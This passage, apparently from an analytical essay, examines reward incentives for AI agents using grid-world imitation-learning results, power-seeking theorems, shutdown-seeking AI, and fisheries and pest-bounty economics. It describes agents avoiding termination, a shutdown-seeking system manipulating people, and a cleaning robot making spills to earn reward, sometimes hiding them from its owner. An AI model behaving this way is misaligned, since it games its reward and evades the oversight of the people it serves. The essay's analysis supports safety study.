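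Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculated how much discounting would stop a learner from looping near its goal instead of finishing. They assume an ideal discriminator that gives R for each expert action and 0 for anything else. One step from the goal, the learner can finish and collect R, or it can keep making a wrong move and correcting it, collecting R for each correction. With a discount factor of γ, the loop is worth γR/(1 − γ²). This is at least as much as finishing when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which holds when γ is at least about 0.618. At the usual value of 0.99, looping is worth almost 50 times as much as finishing.

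They also tested the formulas on five small grid-world tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends early only when the agent reaches the goal. The other three tasks can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, opening the blue door ends the episode, and the agent succeeds only if it has already opened the red one. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded.

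| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Learned reward for the end state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Positive or negative | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

Agents with the always-positive reward ran every episode to the time limit. The always-negative reward looks much better, but some of its success may not have come from learning about the expert. In a further test, Jena and colleagues fixed D at 0.5, so the learner lost the same amount at every step and received no information about the expert. It still solved Empty every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing points. In GoToDoor, it went to the nearest door, whatever the colour.

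The third row is the remedy proposed by Kostrikov and colleagues, learning a reward for the state after the end instead of assuming zero. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of it, which did badly on the last three tasks. They suggest this was because it could not distinguish a successful ending from a failed one. Their preferred formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative. It did best here, but Kostrikov and colleagues had found that it tends to make the learner end its episodes early at the start of training, when the discriminator easily recognises the learner's clumsy behaviour and most rewards are therefore negative.

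Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, reports nearly opposite results for six simulated control tasks. The always-positive formula did well on all six, while the one that Jena and colleagues preferred failed completely on three and did poorly on a fourth. The tasks probably explain the difference. In those four, the simulated robot has to keep moving without falling, and a fall ends the episode, so a bias towards staying in the episode favours the right behaviour. The other two tasks run for a fixed time, and all three formulas did well on them.

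This fits the wage calculation. Adding a constant *c* to the reward for every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the return from staying forever and nothing to the return from a terminal state. If every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to the return of every plan, so their ranking doesn't change.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turns the problem into a quick test with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. In one version every step earns 1 point, so the agent should stay. In the other every step loses 1 point, so it should leave. Freire and colleagues ran three existing implementations of the imitation-learning algorithm GAIL on both versions. Two matched the expert when staying was right and did worse than random when leaving was right. The third had the opposite bias. Testing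 on only one version would have made a biased implementation look like a good imitator.

These programs are now mostly of historical interest, but the test is still useful because it takes almost no time and catches a zero that nobody chose.

### Counting the rewards that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) has a result about what can be predicted when an agent's reward is unknown. It applies to agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited run. A single reward of any size adds nothing to that average, so only the pattern the agent finally settles into matters.

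Suppose the agent can settle in one of three states: switched off, in the hall or in the kitchen. One state gives a reward of 0 per step, another 1 and another 3, but nobody knows which is which. In two of the six possible arrangements, being switched off gives the reward of 3, so the agent switches off. It stays on in the other four. If there were nine rooms to settle in, staying on would be best in nine-tenths of the arrangements.

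Turner and colleagues prove a general form of this. They consider every way of rearranging a reward function's rewards among the states. If the agent can settle in at least one other state, at least as many arrangements favour ending up somewhere other than a given state as favour ending up in it. An agent can pass through an ordinary state but can't leave a terminal one, so agents of this kind tend to avoid entering terminal states at all. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where the game ends when a ghost catches the player. If the rules stay the same but the rewards vary, staying alive is better than dying at once for most rewards.

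The proof assumes a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and exactly optimal behaviour. "Most" means most rearrangements, each counted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents are rarely optimal, that many real tasks hide part of the state, and that designers try to choose good rewards instead of picking an arrangement at random. Turner and Tadepalli extend the approach in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* to more kinds of decision-makers, including ones that choose at random or learn from experience.

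Another assumption matters more for the cleaning robot. In this model, the terminal state can have any reward, which the agent then collects for ever, whereas the usual convention sets that reward to zero. Under that convention, stopping is never the best choice if every other state has a positive reward, and always the best choice if every other state has a negative one, however the rewards are rearranged among those states. A designer who knows the signs of the rewards can therefore predict more from them than from the count.

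The philosopher David Thorstad has objected to using results like this to predict that AI systems will seize power. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an agent that values being switched off at 3 and every alternative at 2 or less, so it switches itself off. Most rearrangements of its values would make it stay on, but the agent acts on the values it has. A defender of the prediction could reply that slightly different training might have given the agent one of those other arrangements. Thorstad answers with the example of a person about to help an old lady across the street. There are many ways to harm her, so most rearrangements of the person's values would favour a crime, but this does not mean that the person could easily have become a criminal.

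Thorstad also imagines replacing the single switched-off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. The same method of counting states now implies that most rewards favour entering Dreamland. If agents would do this, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would instead see that Dreamland is much like being switched off, the number of states was never a good guide to their behaviour. An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), argues that a result which assumes almost nothing about an agent's designers cannot show what agents will do once designers have used their judgement.

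Thorstad sets aside the average-reward result to keep the mathematics manageable, but the Dreamland objection seems to apply to it too, because the agent could settle in any of Dreamland's many states. The objections do not affect the proof, but they make the count a poor substitute for calculating returns when somebody has specified the reward. When nobody knows what goal a trained agent has acquired, the count may still be a reasonable first guess, but it depends heavily on how finely the modeller divides the states.

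### When finishing ends the agent

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown. Such a system must be running to pursue its goal, and it stops running when it succeeds. It gains nothing by staying on, so if it had free access to its off switch, it would shut down at once without doing any useful work. Goldstein and Robinson therefore want designers to put obstacles in the way of shutdown and remove them once the system has done useful work. If the system became capable enough to get past the obstacles, it would switch itself off, which they regard as a safety feature.

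Soares and colleagues had objected in 2015 that such a system would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. It might respond to a request for pictures of cute animals with disturbing ones, because those would get it switched off sooner. The system could be harmful, or merely useless because its owners keep having to switch it off.

Goldstein and Robinson reply that this shows the obstacles need better design. The system's misbehaviour ends in shutdown, so designers can correct the mistake in the next version. They could also respond to misbehaviour by shutting the system down very slowly, so that cooperating becomes the faster way to reach shutdown. This is a fair answer when the provocation is an unpleasant picture, but it is less convincing when the provocation does lasting harm before anyone can shut the system down. Goldstein and Robinson also leave open whether adequate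 obstacles are possible for a superintelligent system.

They also mention that training might accidentally produce a system whose goal is to shut down as many times as possible. This would be a repeated-event goal, and the system would need somebody to keep switching it back on.

### Wine that always improves

Every agent so far has had a best plan, even if its designer would dislike it. John Pollock's *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983) describes a case with no best plan. An immortal person owns a bottle of Ever Better Wine, which improves for ever. Whenever they think of opening it, they would do better to wait another day. But if they always wait, they never drink the wine, which is worse than opening it on any day.

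Suppose the wine is worth t/(t + 1) if the owner opens it at step *t*. It is worth 0.5 at step 1, 0.9 at step 9 and 0.99 at step 99. The value keeps rising towards 1 but never reaches it, so every stopping time has a better one after it. This happens whenever the rewards keep growing, even if they never exceed a fixed limit.

Discounting gives this problem an answer. Seen from step 0, opening the wine at step *t* is worth

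γᵗ × t/(t + 1)

Waiting from step *t* to step *t* + 1 multiplies the wine's value by 1 + 1/(t(t + 2)), and discounting multiplies the result by γ. With γ = 0.99, the two effects cancel at *t* = 9, where t(t + 2) = 99. Steps 9 and 10 therefore tie as the best times, each worth about 0.82. Before step 9 the wine improves faster than the discount reduces its value, and after step 10 it improves more slowly. With γ = 0.999, the best time is step 31, worth about 0.94.

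This agent postpones but does finish. Someone who saw it ignore the bottle for eight steps might wrongly conclude that it was trying to keep the wine.

A cost of waiting can have the same effect without any discounting. If storage costs 0.01 a step, the owner should open the bottle at step 9, because the next step would improve the wine by only 1/110. But this works only if the cost eventually exceeds the improvement from waiting another step. If the wine gains a full point every step and storage costs half a point, waiting is always worthwhile, so the owner never drinks the wine.

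Discounting can fail in a similar way. If the wine's value grows by 2 percent a step, then at γ = 0.99 waiting one more step multiplies its discounted value by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, and the owner never opens it. At 1 percent growth, the product is just under 1 and the owner should open it at once. If the value grows by a constant factor *g* per step, a designer should check whether gγ is below 1.

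Gambling can produce the same trap. Suppose an agent starts with 1 point and can either keep what it has or toss a coin that triples its points on heads and loses them all on tails. Each toss multiplies the expected total by 1.5, so an agent that maximises expected points always tosses again. After ten tosses it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding 59,049 points, and otherwise it has nothing. If it never stops, it is practically certain to lose everything. Discounting would stop it only if the discount factor were below two-thirds. With a factor of 0.99, each toss still multiplies the discounted expected total by 1.485.

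### The procrastination paradox

The wine's owner has a reason to wait because the wine is improving. In the *procrastination paradox*, an agent can put off a job forever even though waiting brings no benefit. The paradox comes from research on AI systems that must rely on later versions of themselves or on successors they have built.

Imagine a button and an endless series of steps, with one agent in charge at each step. All the agents have the same goal, which is that somebody presses the button at some point. Success is worth 1 whenever it comes, and never pressing is worth 0. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can establish that somebody will press it later. The first agent might reason as follows:

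1. The next agent has my goal and reasons as I do, and I trust its reasoning.
2. It will press the button unless it has established that somebody will press it later.
3. If it has established that, then it is true, because its reasoning is trustworthy.
4. So somebody will press the button at the next step or after it, whatever I do now.
5. I can therefore leave the button alone.

The second agent can reason the same way about the third, and so on, so nobody presses the button even though each agent was sure that somebody would.

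No single agent makes an obvious mistake. Each is confident because the next one is, and the series has no last agent whose confidence depends on actually pressing. The belief "somebody will press it later" at one step is consistent with the same belief at the next, so comparing the beliefs would not reveal that they are all false.

The agents have a result goal, ◇p. The paradox shows what can happen to such a goal if we drop Creel and colleagues' assumption that agents do not put off acting indefinitely.

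Discounting removes the paradox by making later presses worth less. If pressing the button now is worth 1, pressing it at the next step is worth γ, and pressing it after that is worth even less. With γ = 0.99, even an agent that is certain its successor will press the button compares 1 with 0.99 and presses it now. A promise to press the button also loses value as agents keep passing it on, and after 500 postponements it is worth less than 0.01.

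Suppose instead that the series has a finite horizon and stops after 100 steps. The last agent has no successor to rely on, so it presses the button if nobody else has. The 99th agent knows this and can safely leave the job to the last one, and so can all the agents before it. The button gets pressed, but perhaps not until the final step, because these agents have no reason to hurry.

The deadline must also stay fixed. Suppose an agent owns the Ever Better Wine, does not discount, and at every step makes a new plan for the next 100 steps. It would always plan to open the bottle 100 steps from now, so it would never open it. No real machine runs for ever, so the pure paradox is an idealisation, but people build planners with moving horizons, and managers extend deadlines.

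### Binding oneself

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, 2004) discusses a related puzzle. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden, and she cares more about staying than about any amount of apple. Satan advises her to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many of the others, she can eat one more and still stay. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave anyway and may as well have the extra piece. Either way she should take the piece, and the same argument applies to every piece.

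Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argue that the ability to make binding commitments can save a perfectly rational agent from a certain loss. If Eve has to decide about each piece of apple as it comes, she may take them all and lose the Garden, even though she reasons perfectly well about each one. Committing herself in advance to taking, say, the first thousand pieces and no more would give her plenty of apple and let her stay in the Garden.

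One objection is that a rational agent should have been choosing between whole plans from the beginning. This gives the agent a best plan for the button, since pressing it at the first step succeeds and no other plan does better, while always leaving it to the next agent fails. There is no best plan for the wine or the apple, because a plan to stop at step 1,000, for example, is worse than a plan to stop at step 1,001. A plan is also only useful if the agent keeps to it, and when step 1,000 arrives, waiting once more will look better, as it did at every earlier step.

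Designers of artificial agents can bind the agent themselves by setting a step after which the wine is worth nothing. Any deadline they pick will be arbitrary, but it need not sacrifice much value. If the wine is worth t/(t + 1) at step t, an agent that must open the bottle by step 99 can get 0.99, and waiting longer would add less than 0.01.

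## Calculating whether it pays to keep the target alive

A hunter who leaves some deer alone may find more of them next year, so preserving a target that breeds can be an investment. Economists studying fisheries worked out when this investment is worthwhile, and their answer applies to any agent that maximises discounted reward and gets that reward from something that regrows.

The simplest case has a *sole owner*, who alone decides how much to take. Suppose the owner has a lake of fish and earns 1 point for each fish caught, no matter how many. The owner loses no points by catching fish and earns none for fish left in the water.

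### Fish against interest

Economists usually express impatience as a *discount rate*, δ (delta), which works like an interest rate. At δ = 0.1, a point now is worth as much as 1.1 points next year.

If the owner catches one more fish today, the point is worth 1 + δ next year. If the owner leaves it, next year's stock contains that fish plus whatever it has added to the stock's growth. Let F(X) be the number of fish that a stock of X gains in a year, births minus natural deaths. F′(X) is then the growth that one additional fish contributes, so leaving it brings 1 + F′(X). The owner should leave the last fish if F′(X) is greater than δ and catch it if F′(X) is smaller. The best stock is where the two are equal:

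F′(X) = δ

Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, derives the same rule and points out that it may have no solution. If a species grows more slowly than other investments even when it is rare, waiting for it to regrow does not pay.

In a crowded lake, one more fish adds little because it competes with the others for food. The standard *logistic* formula describes this:

F(X) = rX(1 − X/K)

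Here *r* is the growth rate of a very small stock with plenty of room, and *K* is the capacity of the lake, the stock at which births only just replace deaths. One more fish adds F′(X) = r(1 − 2X/K), and setting this equal to δ gives the best stock:

X = (K/2)(1 − δ/r)

With r = 0.5, K = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the owner should keep 400 fish. They add 0.5 × 400 × 0.6 = 120 fish a year, which the owner can catch every year without shrinking the stock.

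Adding up the returns confirms this. An owner who starts with a full lake can take 600 fish at once and 120 a year afterwards, which is worth 600 + 120/0.1 = 1,800 points. Keeping 500 fish gives the largest sustainable catch, 125 a year, but is worth only 500 + 125/0.1 = 1,750 points. Catching all the fish at once is worth 1,000 points.

| Discount rate | Equivalent γ | Stock the owner keeps | Yearly catch |
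|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 490 | 125 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 400 | 120 |
| 0.25 | 0.800 | 250 | 94 |
| 0.4 | 0.714 | 100 | 45 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.667 or less | 0 | 0 |

At a discount rate of 0.5 or more, the owner wipes out the stock, because the fish population never grows faster than money earning interest at that rate.

The second column uses the conversion γ = 1/(1 + δ), which *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production* (Olson and Roy, 1996) also uses. It holds only if γ and δ refer to the same length of time. The table uses years, but an artificial agent might act once a day. With γ = 0.99 per day, a point a year from now is worth less than 3 percent of a point today. The fish grow by at most 50 percent a year, or about 0.11 percent a day, while the agent discounts by about 1 percent a day, so it would empty the lake. An agent with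 the same γ per year would keep 490 fish. To preserve any fish, the daily agent would need a γ above about 0.9989.

### Clark's result and the cost of catching the last fish

In the early 1970s, economists mostly blamed overfishing on competition. In 1973, the mathematician Colin Clark argued in *Science* that a company with a fishery to itself "might actually prefer extermination to conservation" (quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish*, 2007). The example of the lake where fishing costs nothing shows how this could happen, but Clark's theory also includes the cost of catching the fish.

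Let *p* be the price of a fish and c(X) the cost of catching one when the stock is X. Fish are usually easier to find when there are more of them, so c(X) falls as X rises. Reed and Echavarría Heras, in *The Conservation and Exploitation of Vulnerable Resources*, build on Clark's rule for the best stock, which is

F′(X) − c′(X)F(X)/(p − c(X)) = δ

The new term accounts for the savings from leaving a fish in the water. One more fish changes the cost of catching each of the others by c′(X), which is negative, so subtracting the term raises the return on leaving the fish.

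Lozada (2019), in *Notes on Fisheries Economics*, sets out exact conditions under which no positive stock satisfies this rule, slightly extending a result in Clark's textbook:

- An empty lake produces no fish, and each additional fish adds less growth than the one before.
- Catching gets cheaper as the stock grows, but the savings from each additional fish do not increase.
- The price is higher than the cost of catching even the last fish.
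- The discount rate is more than twice the growth rate of a very small stock, or δ > 2F′(0).

Clark concluded that extinction is then the best policy. Lozada calls this hasty, because the lack of a steady stock does not rule out an endless cycle of fishing and recovery. Lozada's objection applies when the price varies with the catch, as in the market he studies. With a constant price, the cycle is also worse than catching everything, so Clark's conclusion holds for the lake.

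These conditions guarantee extinction, but extinction can also pay at lower discount rates. Suppose a fish sells for 1, and the cost of catching one falls linearly from 0.9 for the last fish to zero when the lake is full. The owner now fishes continuously, and the other numbers stay the same. The fourth condition requires a discount rate above 1, but the owner already does best by catching every fish at 0.6. At 0.58, an owner with a full lake does best by keeping about 171 fish. This discount rate is still higher than the fish's fastest growth rate, but a larger stock makes fishing cheaper, and the savings just make up the difference.

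The third condition is often the one that fails. The economist Vernon Smith argued that harvesting a slow-growing species to extinction could be best for society as a whole. In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (1982), Sinn objected that this depended on how Smith modelled the catch. In Smith's model, a small enough crew could make a profit however few fish remained. Sinn thought it more plausible that each fisher's catch falls towards zero as the fish become rare, whatever the size of the crew. The cost of catching another fish then rises without limit, so the owner stops while some are left.

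If catching a fish costs 100/X when X fish remain, for example, the cost reaches the price of 1 at 100 fish, and even the most impatient owner stops there. An owner with a discount rate of 0.5, who would empty the lake if catching were free, now keeps 250 fish. At a rate of 0.1, the best stock is about 471, compared with 400 if catching were free.

Sinn allows for exceptions. Fish such as the Peruvian anchovy gather in dense schools, so they may stay cheap to catch down to the last one. A species can also die out after the fishing stops if too few animals remain to sustain it.

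Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn calculated the costs for four real fisheries: two Pacific tuna stocks, and Australia's northern tiger prawn and orange roughy. The University of Washington reports that in all four, fishing would start to lose money long before the stock was gone. Once the stock had recovered to the most profitable level, boats could make about the same catch with 20 to 30 percent less effort. Clark's result concerns owners who can profit from the last fish. These owners could not, so the findings don't contradict his result, although the university presents them as doing so. Artificial agents may often be closer to Clark's case, since reaching the last target in a game might take only a few more steps.

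### Small stocks

At a discount rate of 0.58, the owner in the straight-line example keeps 171 fish, but only if the lake has enough fish to start with. If it has 20, catching them all earns 2.18 points. Letting them multiply to 171 would take about 4.6 years, and the profits from then on are worth only 2.12 today, so the owner catches them all. With 50 fish, waiting is worth 6.36 and catching them all 6.13, so the owner lets them grow.

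In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979) found a similar pattern when the net benefit is not proportional to the catch. If the discount rate exceeds the species' growth potential, extinction is optimal when the initial stock is small, but not necessarily when it is large.

Patient owners can also put small stocks at risk. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, studied species with a *minimum viable stock*, below which deaths exceed births. She proved that if the owner can still profit from catching animals below that minimum, driving the species to extinction is the owner's best choice from any stock close enough to it, even at a low discount rate. Just above the minimum, the stock grows so slowly that the profits from rebuilding it would take a very long time to arrive.

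Suppose a species needs 100 animals to survive, and the surplus above 100 grows by 10 percent a year. A herd of 200 is worth 1,000 points to its owner, who discounts future points at 5 percent a year. A herd of 101 takes 49 years to reach 200, and 1,000 points in 49 years are worth about 92 today. Killing all 101 now, at one point each, yields 101 points, so the owner kills them. A herd of 110 takes only 25 years to reach 200, which makes the future herd worth about 295 points today, so the owner keeps it. An agent that preserves a healthy population might therefore kill the animals that remain after a disease.

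### Good years, bad years and collapse

Variation in growth does not have to change the owner's plan. Suppose the growth rate in the costless lake is 0.8 in good years and 0.2 in bad ones, and that both are equally likely. At a discount rate of 0.1, the owner still leaves 400 fish each year, because the average growth rate remains 0.5. The catch is 192 fish after a good year and 48 after a bad one. This answer depends on the owner earning the same amount for every fish and on the stock never falling below 400 without fishing.

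The risk of losing the whole stock does change the plan. If the owner's actions don't affect the chance of a collapse, the risk adds to the discount rate, as Reed and Echavarría Heras show. The same was true for the robot that a colleague might put away. If the lake has a 10 percent chance each year of losing all its fish before the next catch, the owner's effective discount rate rises from 0.1 to about 0.22, and the best stock falls from 400 to about 278.

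If a smaller stock is more likely to collapse, the owner also has a reason to keep more fish as a safeguard. Reed and Echavarría Heras find that either effect can be stronger, depending on how quickly the risk falls as the stock grows. Similarly, whether an agent becomes more careful with targets it might lose to a rival or a designer's patch depends on whether care makes that loss less likely.

### Earning something from the living stock

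So far, the owner has valued living fish only for future catches. But a lake might also attract paying divers, and wild plants can supply genes for new crops. When Fisher adds a benefit from the living stock to the model, the best stock to keep is larger, although extinction remains possible.

Suppose each fish in the costless lake also earns *w* points a year while it is alive. The owner now compares F′(X) + w with δ, so the best stock becomes

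X = (K/2)(1 − (δ − w)/r)

At a discount rate of 0.5, the owner previously caught everything, but with w = 0.1 the best stock is 100. At a discount rate of 0.1 and w = 0.2, the best stock is 600, more than the 500 that would give the largest catch. If w reaches 0.6 at that discount rate, the owner stops fishing.

Olson and Roy prove more generally that conservation can be the best policy even if the discount rate is higher than the species' growth rate at every stock size. This requires the living stock to improve the owner's returns enough, either directly or by making harvesting cheaper.

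They also give an example in which the result depends on the starting stock. The species grows slowly when rare, faster at medium numbers, and slowly again when crowded. One more animal never adds more than 37 percent to the next period's growth. At a discount rate of 0.1, the owner conserves the species from any starting stock. At 0.45, the owner harvests a small stock to extinction but conserves a larger one. At 0.47, it pays to exterminate small and large stocks and to conserve only those in between. The owner of a large stock gains less from investing in next year's stock, and so harvests down to a level from which rebuilding is no longer worthwhile. Testing an agent only with plenty of targets and with very few could therefore miss the cases in which it preserves them.

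### Sharing the lake

The sole owner of a lake can leave a fish in the water and catch it later, but someone who shares the lake may lose it to a neighbour. Each user of an open stock keeps the profit from what they take, while everyone shares the loss of future harvests (Holden and McDonald-Madden, 2017).

Suppose two people fish the costless lake and each expects to get half of next year's fish. A fish that one of them spares becomes at most 1.5 fish, of which that person gets 0.75. Catching it now gives them 1, so neither person spares any, even if they don't discount the future. With ten people, the fish would have to multiply more than tenfold in a year for sparing one to be worthwhile. The two could agree on limits, but each would have a reason to break the agreement unless the other could detect the breach and respond.

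Costs can stop the fishing before the last fish is gone. When catching a fish costs 100/X and newcomers keep arriving as long as there is any profit, the stock falls to 100. The sole owner with a discount rate of 0.1 would have kept 471. As Reed and Echavarría Heras recount, Clark showed that this kind of open access has the same outcome as a sole owner with an infinite discount rate, who gives no weight to future catches. This is true however patient the individual fishers are.

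Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, concludes that a species' survival depends on how its minimum viable population compares with the smallest population that anyone can exploit at a profit. Suppose fishing in the lake stops being profitable once only 100 fish are left. If the fish need a stock of 50 to survive, they recover or hold steady after fishing stops. If they need 150, they die out even though nobody finds it worthwhile to catch the last hundred.

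Hilborn therefore expects profit to encourage conservation only where individuals or groups have their own shares of the catch, rather than racing each other for it. Similarly, a fox shooter who spares a vixen for next year's bounty may lose it if other people can shoot her first. The StarCraft agents that let enemy shields recover didn't face this problem because they earned their reward as a team. If each agent had earned points only for the damage it did itself, waiting for the shields would have risked leaving the points to another agent. Even if a designer sees that competing agents don't preserve their targets, an agent working alone might.

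### Keeping the target in the condition that pays

The owner who keeps 400 fish has removed 600 from a lake that could support 1,000. Each year the stock grows to 520, and the owner kills 120. The owner preserves the stock but has no reason to protect any particular fish.

The owner also has a reason to change the fish. At a discount rate of 0.1, the full lake is worth 1,800 points. If the growth rate doubled from 0.5 to 1, the best stock would rise to 450, the yearly catch would be about 248, and the lake would be worth 3,025. The owner would pay up to 1,225 points for a treatment that doubled the growth rate, even if it left the fish in constant pain. Pain would affect the calculation only if it slowed their growth, made them harder to catch or lowered their price. Paying the owner for living fish would not give the owner a reason to spare them pain, since *w* rewards the number of fish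 and not how well they live. An owner paid for healthy fish would have a reason to keep them healthy, but only in the ways that affect the payment.

*Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about the dangers of advanced AI, responds to the hope that such systems would protect humans as conservationists protect wildlife. It mainly argues that an AI would probably end up with strange desires of its own and no wish to protect people. Even if an AI did want to preserve people, that wish might be mixed with its other preferences, as it is in humans, who protect pandas more eagerly than giant earwigs and might alter parasites to make them less cruel. An AI might similarly keep people but breed them without loneliness or without music. The fishery calculations cannot settle the first argument, which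 is a prediction about what training will produce. They do support the second, because an agent can have an excellent reason to keep its target in existence and no reason to keep it as it is. The page concludes that developers would probably have to make an AI care specifically about people leading flourishing lives. Keeping people in a bad condition would always work against that goal, but it would hinder an AI that needed people for some other purpose only if their condition interfered with that purpose.

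## When the agent can create the need it serves

The owner of a lake can get more fish by waiting. A robot in a clean room where no dust settles gains nothing by waiting, but it can make its own dirt to clean. Whether it has reason to do so depends on how much it loses by making a spill.

### The spilling inequality

Suppose the robot receives *r* points for each cleaning and loses *c* points for each spill, while waiting and stopping earn it nothing. It has just cleaned the room. If it stops now, it earns nothing more. If it spills now and cleans at the next step, it loses c at once and gains r one step later, so the two steps together are worth γr − c. Spilling pays exactly when

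c < γr

With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, the robot spills whenever spilling loses it less than 0.9 points. With a loss of 0.95 points, it would still gain 0.05 points per round if delay did not matter. But the delay reduces the value of the cleaning by 0.1 points, so the robot does not spill.

After one round the robot is back in a clean room with the same choice, so if spilling pays once, it pays every time. Counting from a dirty room, each round consists of a cleaning worth r and, one step later, a spill that costs γc. A new round begins every two steps, so the whole cycle is worth

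(r − γc)/(1 − γ²)

With c = 0.2 this is 0.82/0.19, or about 4.3. A robot that cleans once and stops gets 1.

Impatience led the lake's owner to empty it, but does little to stop a robot from spilling. Even at γ = 0.5, the robot would spill at c = 0.2, because it waits only one step for its reward. Impatience matters more when the need takes time to develop. If a spill has to stand for *k* steps before it counts as dirt, the condition becomes c < γᵏr. At γ = 0.9, a delay of 20 steps lowers the limit on c from 0.9 to about 0.12.

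A supply of free dirt also lowers the limit. Suppose dust settles on a clean floor with probability *d* at each step. Waiting then sometimes brings the robot dirt at no cost, and comparing the returns from waiting and spilling gives

c < γr(1 − d)/(1 + γd)

At d = 0.5 the limit is about 0.31. A robot that loses 0.2 points per spill stops spilling once d exceeds about 0.65. So it might work for years in a dusty workshop without spilling anything, then start spilling when its owner moves it to a cleaner building.

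### What raises the cost

In practice, c includes the battery charge and time that a spill uses, and whatever the robot expects to lose if somebody notices. Suppose the owner catches the robot after a fraction *p* of its spills, before it can clean, and switches it off. The condition becomes c < γ(1 − p)r. With the numbers above, the owner would have to catch 78 percent of spills to make spilling not worthwhile. Being switched off would deprive this robot only of the rewards from its own spills. A robot that also earned points from ordinary dust would lose those too, so a lower catch rate would deter it.

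If the owner instead deducts 5 points for each spill they catch and leaves the robot running, catching 14 percent of spills is enough to deter the robot from spilling. A large penalty can therefore make up for poor supervision, but it also gives the robot a reason to spill where the owner is less likely to notice, such as behind the sofa.

Competition also lowers the limit. If a second robot beats the first to the dirt half of the time, the first can expect only r/2 from its spill, and the limit falls to 0.45.

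### Rats and cobras

Bounties on pests put people in the robot's position, and two colonial schemes are the stock examples. The evidence for them is very unequal.

In *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, Michael Vann, the historian of the Hanoi scheme, told Franceschini that he came across it in 1995 in a French archive file called "Destruction of Animals in the City". The file held about a hundred identical forms from April to July 1902, recording the rats killed in two districts. The daily figure rose from a few hundred to many thousands, then fell to nothing. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives a count of 20,112 for 21 June.

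The forms did not record the reasons for the rise or the fall, and Vann spent two decades piecing together the rest. He says the authorities took three months to discover that people were selling the tails and releasing the rats to breed, and that a smuggling network was bringing in more from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

The bounty and the daily counts are well documented. The evidence for breeding and smuggling is what the authorities found, as reported by Vann, and nobody seems to know how much of either took place. The daily counts can't show this because they are counts of tails, and a tail doesn't show whether the rat is dead.

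The tail rule also made c close to zero. Once catchers had a rat's tail, they earned nothing more by killing the rat, so they lost nothing by letting it go. Even a small chance of catching its young themselves therefore made releasing it worthwhile, though somebody else might catch them instead.

In the other, more famous story, British officials in Delhi supposedly paid for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect the money, and the breeders let their snakes go when the payments stopped. The economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001. In *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian conservation group, searched newspapers and government papers from the period and found no documentation of a breeding operation and no record of a prosecution.

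It did find repeated suspicions that people bred snakes for rewards. In 1873, a London newspaper reported that the government in Madras had paid £15,728 in a year for more than 1.25 million snakes and had then cut the reward. "It was alleged", the report said, that some people bred cobras for the money. The writer doubted this, since there was so much wild scrub that there seemed no limit to the snakes people could catch. Four years later, the government of Bombay argued that higher rewards would "put a premium on breeding them", but cited no cases. In 1907, a member of the British parliament stated as fact that snake charmers bred snakes for the reward. The minister ignored the claim and replied that all of India usually spent no more than £200 a year on such rewards (Hansard, 1907). None of these documents places the alleged breeding in Delhi.

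When the Bombay government eventually asked naturalists, H. M. Phipson, secretary of the Bombay Natural History Society, answered in June 1887 that breeding for the reward was "highly improbable". The society's journal printed his letter under the title *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward*. As far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement, and the two local vipers would have needed a carefully built snake house. He thought the rumours probably came from people who found snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, in case the young were venomous and earned a reward. He wanted the government to encourage this. This was reasonable because the eggs would probably have hatched anyway, so the collectors were not adding to the number of snakes.

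In 1891 Sir Joseph Fayrer, the India Office's senior medical adviser, came close to stating the inequality when he wrote that "it would never pay to breed poisonous snakes", given how long they take to grow. That slow growth makes k large. But Phipson's egg collectors could apparently claim rewards for newly hatched snakes, and if so, a breeder would not have had to wait. Phipson's evidence that nobody knew how to breed cobras in captivity is a stronger objection, as is the supply of wild cobras, which corresponds to the dust in the robot's room. Edward Nicholson, a doctor who ran a trial in Bangalore in 1873, put the local population at about 1,000 cobras per square mile.

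Nicholson himself expected people to exploit a reward by importing and storing snakes, which is much cheaper than breeding them. According to the British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012), he paid 8 annas a cobra and received bags of up to 20 at a time, then cut the rate to 3 annas and received far fewer. He concluded that a low reward would make no difference to the number of cobras, and that a high one would lead people to fetch them from distant places and keep them alive "until required for the market".

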